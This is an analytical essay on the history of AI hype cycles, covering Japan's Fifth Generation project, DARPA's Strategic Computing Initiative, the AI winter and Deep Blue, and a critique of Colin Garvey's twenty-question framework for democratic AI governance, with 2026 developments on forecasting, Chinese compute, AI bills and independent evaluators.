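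Feigenbaum dismissed Roland and Shiman's book as the work of a historian whose agenda was to show Kahn looking after his friends. He was hardly neutral, since his own laboratory won a contract under the programme. But the two accounts of the influence of *The Fifth Generation* are compatible. Kahn had his reasons before the book existed, and Cooper probably found it useful. It is hard to tell how useful from a recollection 24 years later, and members of Congress had other reasons to become alarmed, such as *Newsweek*'s July 1983 cover story on the Japanese project. The Pentagon was interested too. Weizenbaum quotes a passage in which an unnamed official there tells Feigenbaum and McCorduck that it will fund an American Fifth Generation if they "can think of a good defense application".

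That official was asking for a promise, and DARPA made several. It spent an extra $1 billion on the Initiative between 1983 and 1993. A review of Roland and Shiman's book in *Issues in Science and Technology* lists the intended products as an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robot vehicles for the Army. The underlying machines were supposed to see, hear, speak and think like a human. Garvey's claim that a threat took over because AI's promises had become worthless is therefore wrong about the largest American programme. Fear of Japan made the case more urgent, but Congress was also paying for specific things that researchers had said they could build.

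Garvey says the Initiative's budget inspired the European Community's ESPRIT programme, worth $1.5 billion over five years. But his source for that sum dates from November 1983, when DARPA's plan was only days old. Britain's $500 million Alvey project grew out of a 1982 committee report, which also predates the book.

### The bust

In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor and not the McDermott of XCON, introduced a conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". Startups were multiplying, and anyone with a few months' experience could get a well-paid job. McDermott felt a "deep unease" and described a worst case five years ahead. DARPA's vehicles would not run, the Fifth Generation project would fail, and Japan would get out of computing. The startups would go out of business, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". He said some people called this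 the "AI winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

Haigh writes that the apocalypse took place "just as described", which is nearly true of the United States. DARPA abandoned its flagship autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, two years ahead of McDermott's schedule. The agency's speech recognition work went well, but other projects disappointed, and budget cuts added to the pressure. Its leaders then moved its computing effort to high-performance computing, which uses machines built for very large numerical calculations. Japan did not behave as McDermott had imagined. MITI extended the Fifth Generation project by a year and followed it with a two-year programme to spread the results.

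Feigenbaum's companies ran into problems that he had not warned of in his book on Japan. Teknowledge quarrelled with Stanford over the rights to EMYCIN and spent a million dollars writing a replacement. Feigenbaum recalled that by the time it was ready, a modest version for small computers cost $99. IntelliCorp's customers used its software to learn how to build expert systems, then rewrote the systems in ordinary programming languages because their computing departments refused to support LISP, the language AI researchers preferred.

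These stories complicate the Dreyfus brothers' verdict that the product did not perform as promised. Some customers seem to have left because they had learned to manage without the vendor. Feigenbaum helped to found both companies, so he had reason to prefer this explanation. Haigh, who had no such stake, stresses the customers who never acquired the skills to use the software. Either way, upkeep and price were partly to blame, and a business could fail even if its rules were good.

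Haigh agrees with Garvey about this AI winter but adds that it may have been mainly American and British, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Garvey's charge of a double standard

Garvey argues that Americans judged Japan's project more strictly than their own. As evidence, he quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "we've got the money".

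Whether Japan failed depends on which goal it is judged against. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project* lists five models of parallel machine, one with 512 processors, about half the number originally planned. By Furukawa's figures, each processor ran at roughly 200,000 inferences a second, so 512 of them working together perfectly would just reach the bottom of the target range. That is a respectable result for hardware, but a poor one measured against Moto-oka's claims about human intelligence.

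In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Bibel thought the project would count as a "total failure" if judged by its economic impact so far, but he considered this the wrong test for basic research. He praised its use of logic as a common basis for machines and software. Evan Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* suggests that American visitors missed what the project was trying to do because they looked for their own goals in it. Both accounts support Garvey's view that the American verdict was too simple.

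The other half of his charge is weaker. Roland and Shiman write that the Initiative "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised", and Garvey cites their book. DARPA's own leaders had judged the programme harshly enough to redirect it. The book's history does give him some support. DARPA commissioned it, argued with the historians for years over who would control the findings, and withdrew its money before they had finished. One official feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one. Garvey may well be right if he meant computer scientists in the early 1990s, but historians did hold the American programme to account.

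### Was 1996 the lowest point?

Garvey places AI's lowest point in February 1996, when the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2. This is an odd choice, because Deep Blue won the first game, which few people had expected. No computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a game at normal tournament speed.

Garvey also calls Deep Blue "an advanced expert system", which makes its defeat look like the last failure of the technology that had driven the boom. But Deep Blue had little in common with a program like MYCIN, which reasoned from a few hundred rules. Although IBM's team built chess knowledge into the way it scored positions, its strength came from searching around 100 million positions a second on special-purpose chips.

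Other measures put the low point much later. Haigh used Google's counts of words in books and found that by 2010 writers mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak, and that the rate was still falling. Between 1995 and 2010 no AI researcher won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Mentions and prizes measure reputation, and research can do well without either. For example, McCune's program proved the Robbins conjecture in the same year as Kasparov's victory.

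## The third boom and Garvey's case for democratic control, 1997–2026

Garvey writes that the second AI winter began to thaw in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He dates the start of the third boom to more than a decade later, when neural networks were revived. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of data, so nobody has to write down what an expert knows. Garvey gives this boom one paragraph at the end of his essay, and about half of it is on China.

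### A Chinese threat with "some substance"

Garvey takes China more seriously than Japan because China's 2017 AI plan "explicitly states the nation's goal of world domination in AI by 2030". The goal is milder in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), where China's State Council aims to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with theory, technology and applications at "world-leading levels". The translation had been public for seven months when the essay appeared, but Garvey's note cites a *Foreign Policy* article with "Dominate" in its title. That source was well informed, since Elsa Kania, who co-wrote it, had helped to translate the plan. But a country can be the main centre of innovation without dominating anyone, and Garvey had just criticised Feigenbaum and McCorduck for treating a Japanese research programme as a bid for world power.

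Other parts of the plan support him. China's planners called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted a "first-mover advantage". They intended military and civilian researchers to share results, as Garvey reports. They also set sales targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. Japan's Fifth Generation project had no sales targets, so anyone worried about a commercial rival had better evidence in 2017 than Americans had in 1983.

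The planners also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Rogier Creemers, another of the plan's translators, called it "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning" in his part of a joint analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*.

Chips are still the weak point. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Ben Cottier and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated that the computers could draw 286 megawatts across four buildings, one of which was not yet running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the other three. They put the computing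 capacity of those three buildings at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

One site is weak evidence about a whole country, and Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese centres that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But chip supply supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing capacity as Nvidia.

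The gap between the models is much smaller. The best openly downloadable models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American ones by some months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, warned in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. China has come this close with much less hardware, which makes it a more substantial competitor than Japan was in AI, but it is still well short of dominance with four years to go.

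In the 1980s the United States responded to Japan mainly by spending money at home. This time it has also restricted China's access to chips, and Epoch AI's researchers attribute much of Huawei's lag to these export controls. If China misses its 2030 goal, some will say the danger was exaggerated and others that the controls worked, and it will be hard to tell who is right.

Garvey soon became more worried about the race than about China. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020), his paper for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, presents the 1980s as a precedent with policy lessons for today's governments. He describes the Japanese announcement as the spark for a global arms race that lasted over a decade. "Arms race" is an odd name for it, because Japan was mostly not competing with the Americans and Europeans who were trying to beat it. Garvey himself found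 that Japan was funding basic research. Any lesson for governments is surely that they should find out what a rival is doing before trying to outspend it.

In the Stanford HAI interview *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey* (2020), Garvey predicted that a decades-long cold war with China over AI would be "a race to the bottom". He complained that large technology companies were persuading officials to spend more on military AI by arguing that the United States had no choice. He thought they should build on democracy instead, since China now shared America's market values. This is compatible with the end of the 2018 essay, because China can be a real rival even if the rivalry is a bad reason to hurry.

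### Forecasts that were too cautious

Garvey's history leads one to expect overpromising in the third boom as well. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems. In September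 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

However, most of these people were not making promises in Garvey's sense, because superforecasters and survey respondents get no grants for saying that AI will do well. Company leaders do raise money on their forecasts, and they were the only group Todd found mostly too optimistic. Garvey would predict the direction of this error, but not its size. By Todd's rule of thumb, whatever the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18, so it took at most three times as long as they predicted. Simon gave a computer ten years to become chess champion, and it took forty, or four times as long.

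The comparison favors the company leaders, because predicting six months ahead is much easier than predicting ten years ahead. Todd also has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, though he judges his own forecasts to have been too slow. Some forecasts were accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Among the tests in that survey, only the cybersecurity forecast was clearly wrong, with a median 20 percentage points too low.

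Todd's revenue figures matter more to Garvey's argument than the test scores do. ARPA paid for AI in the 1960s because of what it might become. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. Their customers are paying for what the products already do, so they have less reason than ARPA had to leave when a prediction fails. Investors, however, could still lose faith. Todd notes that, as most forecasters expected, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, which are the subject of this boom's grandest promises.

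No bust has come so far. If the boom began around 2010, it has lasted about as long as the first one, and AI has mostly met the tests that people set for it in 2025 ahead of schedule.

### Seven kinds of risk

Who decides how people build and use AI matters much more if AI does what its promoters said it would. Garvey took up that question in two short conference papers and a dissertation. In *AI Risk Mitigation through Democratic Governance* (2017), he complained that debate had split between people who saw no risk and people who saw only the risk of human extinction. He thought both positions left nothing to discuss, because the first implied that nothing needed to be done and the second that nothing could be done.

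Garvey proposed seven dimensions of risk instead: military, political, economic, social, environmental, psychophysiological and spiritual. The paper describes only four. The military risk is mainly autonomous weapons. The political risk is voter manipulation, and his example is the 2016 American election. For the economic risk, he cites one estimate that automation threatened 47% of American jobs and another that it threatened 9% of jobs in rich countries generally. He takes the difference as a sign of how little the experts knew. The social risk is that programs trained on human data reproduce human prejudice, for instance in criminal sentencing.

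By the time of Garvey's dissertation, *Averting a.i. catastrophe* (2019), the seventh dimension had changed from "spiritual" to "existential". Garvey had wanted to end the exclusive focus on extinction, but his earlier list left extinction out altogether. Including it as one risk among seven makes his point better. Garvey, a Zen Buddhist monk, remained interested in spiritual risks, and in the Stanford HAI interview he spoke of a "profound kind of spiritual suffering" among young people who see little meaning in the future.

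Garvey criticizes AI safety research for concentrating on technical questions and ignoring the economic and political setting in which people decide to build risky systems. He called purely technical methods "insufficient", which is easy to accept. In the dissertation he went further and argued that the risks in all seven dimensions emerge from technocratic decision-making, in which a small elite profits while a majority bears the danger. This explains a lot about who gets hurt, but it is less convincing as an account of where every danger comes from. A citizens' assembly might reject a system that its designers don't know how to control, but if the assembly approved it, the system would still be uncontrolled.

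### Twenty questions

Garvey took his alternative from his doctoral adviser, Edward Woodhouse, who calls it intelligent trial and error. In *A Framework for Evaluating Barriers to the Democratization of Artificial Intelligence*, Garvey (2018) starts with the fact that Microsoft, Google and IBM all said they wanted to "democratize" AI, by which they meant giving away programming tools. Garvey uses the word to mean popular control. Anyone can download one of China's open models, for example, but the public has no say in what its makers build next.

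The framework has five strategies with four questions each.

| Strategy | Questions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Public deliberation | Did it start early? Does it cover as many different concerns as feasible? Are participants well informed? Is it deep and recurring? |
| Democratic decision-making | Are all significant stakeholders represented? Is the process transparent? Do advocates or critics bear the burden of proof? Do several groups share the authority to decide? |
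| Prudence | Are there stringent initial precautions? Are there extra ones for worst cases and unknowns? Is the scale-up gradual? Can people easily recall, change or stop the technology? |
| Learning from experience | How stringent is testing before sale? Is there extensive, well-funded monitoring by people with different interests? What capacity exists to correct errors? How strong are the incentives to do so? |
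| Appropriate expertise | What counteracts innovators' conflicts of interest? Has anyone studied how the organisations could learn better? Do disadvantaged groups get expert advice? Are skilled communicators involved? |

An assessor scores each question from 1 to 5, adds up the scores and divides by 100:

grade = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q₂₀) / 100

An imaginary delivery robot might get 2, 3, 2 and 1 for deliberation (subtotal 8); 2, 2, 1 and 2 for decision-making (7); 4, 3, 2 and 4 for prudence (13); 3, 2, 4 and 3 for learning (12); and 1, 1, 1 and 3 for expertise (6). Its grade would be 46%.

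The robot's score of 46% is about a third of the way up the scale, or (46 − 20) / 80, because the scale runs from 20% to 100%. No question can score below 1, so a technology that fails every test still gets 20 out of 100. A technology with the middle score on every question gets 60%.

The equal weights are a bigger problem. A technology with no serious precautions could still score 84%, with full marks on sixteen questions and the lowest mark on all four about prudence. The scores also depend on judgement, and Garvey's short paper gives no standard for telling a 2 from a 3. If one assessor scores every question one point higher than another, their totals will differ by 20 percentage points.

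The best reply is to use the twenty answers and ignore the total. Garvey presents the framework as a way to find barriers and suggest how to overcome them, and a row of 1s under prudence is useful for that whatever the sum. To address subjective scoring, a developer, a critic and a user could each fill in the form and then argue about the differences. This would fit the framework's emphasis on competing viewpoints, but Garvey does not propose it.

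He reports no total for AI. His preliminary findings, based on documents, interviews and fieldwork in the United States and Japan, were four barriers:

1. People talk about AI's development as if it were inevitable, which reduces public debate to being for or against it.
2. Military and industrial decisions come from the top, in secret, and exclude most of the people they affect.
3. The pace of research discourages strict precautions at the start and leaves organisations no time to respond to harm.
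4. Industry groups such as the Partnership on AI may be unable to police their own members' conflicts of interest.

### What comes from AI's history and what comes from reactors

Garvey's two bodies of work both address talk of inevitability. Simon and Newell's predictions were an early example. In the Stanford HAI interview, Garvey complains that such talk leaves people nothing to discuss except how to adapt. He also says there that Americans debated automation in the 1960s and the social effects of AI in the 1980s but forgot the debate each time AI collapsed, whereas concern about nuclear power was more continuous and influenced the industry. This lesson does follow from the history, and it supports the question about whether deliberation recurs. The long record of overstated claims likewise supports asking advocates to prove theirs.

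The history can't support the questions about containment or worst cases, because no AI system of 1956–1996 came close to causing a catastrophe. Those questions come from *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), in which Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States. They studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another), damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They attributed the good record partly to luck and to consequences that had yet to arrive, but also to regulators who had behaved more sensibly than expected.

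In the interview, Garvey credits Woodhouse with finding his five strategies in cases like these. But the five in the book are different: protect against the worst, err on the side of caution, test in advance, set priorities and learn from error. These correspond mainly to nine of Garvey's twenty questions, which are the ones on prudence, learning and the burden of proof. Most of the other questions come from democratic theory, including a book Woodhouse wrote with the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

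The nuclear case is even awkward for the democratic half. Morone and Woodhouse found the industry's safety record especially impressive because the Atomic Energy Commission had achieved it with too little outside scrutiny. The case therefore does not show that public control made the technology safe, though there may be excellent reasons to want such control. The book also excludes military technology and nonphysical harm, giving unemployment caused by robots as an example of the latter, but Garvey applies its methods to both.

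Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge in their first chapter that trial and error can be dangerous. A mistake may affect the whole planet, the damage may be irreversible, and the evidence may come late, as with the pesticide DDT, where it took about 25 years. They propose limiting the harm an error could do before allowing the trial. For recombinant DNA, the National Institutes of Health at first banned six classes of experiment and required physical and biological containment for the others, so that an escaped organism would be unlikely to survive. As thousands of experiments passed without harm, it relaxed the rules and eventually dropped most of them. Garvey's questions about initial precautions and worst-case planning follow the same approach.

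It worked because biologists could contain the organisms and test the worst cases in a laboratory. Reactors were harder to contain and test, and their rules became stricter over the years. Containment was impossible with the ozone layer. AI could fall anywhere along this range. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it after an error, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For a system capable of irreversible harm, the framework works only if the precautions succeed the first time, so safety depends on the engineering that Garvey considered insufficient by itself.

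### Three of the questions in 2026

Congress is now considering who should bear the burden of proof about AI's safety. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the publication Transformer compared three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on this question because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Next Web reported in October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that a bill Anthropic had been circulating would put the burden on the government, which could stop a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, so under federal law critics still mostly have to show that a model is dangerous.

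Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR and three other organisations. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This is far more outside scrutiny than ARPA's contractors faced. Garvey's question, however, is about monitoring by people with different interests. These evaluators are all technical specialists working under agreements with the companies they assess, and none of them represents, for example, workers who might lose their jobs.

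The evidence on whether companies rush products to market is mixed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In this case, technical safety work led a company to hold back a product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Garvey wanted a gradual scale-up so that society would have time to respond, and a month is too short for that.
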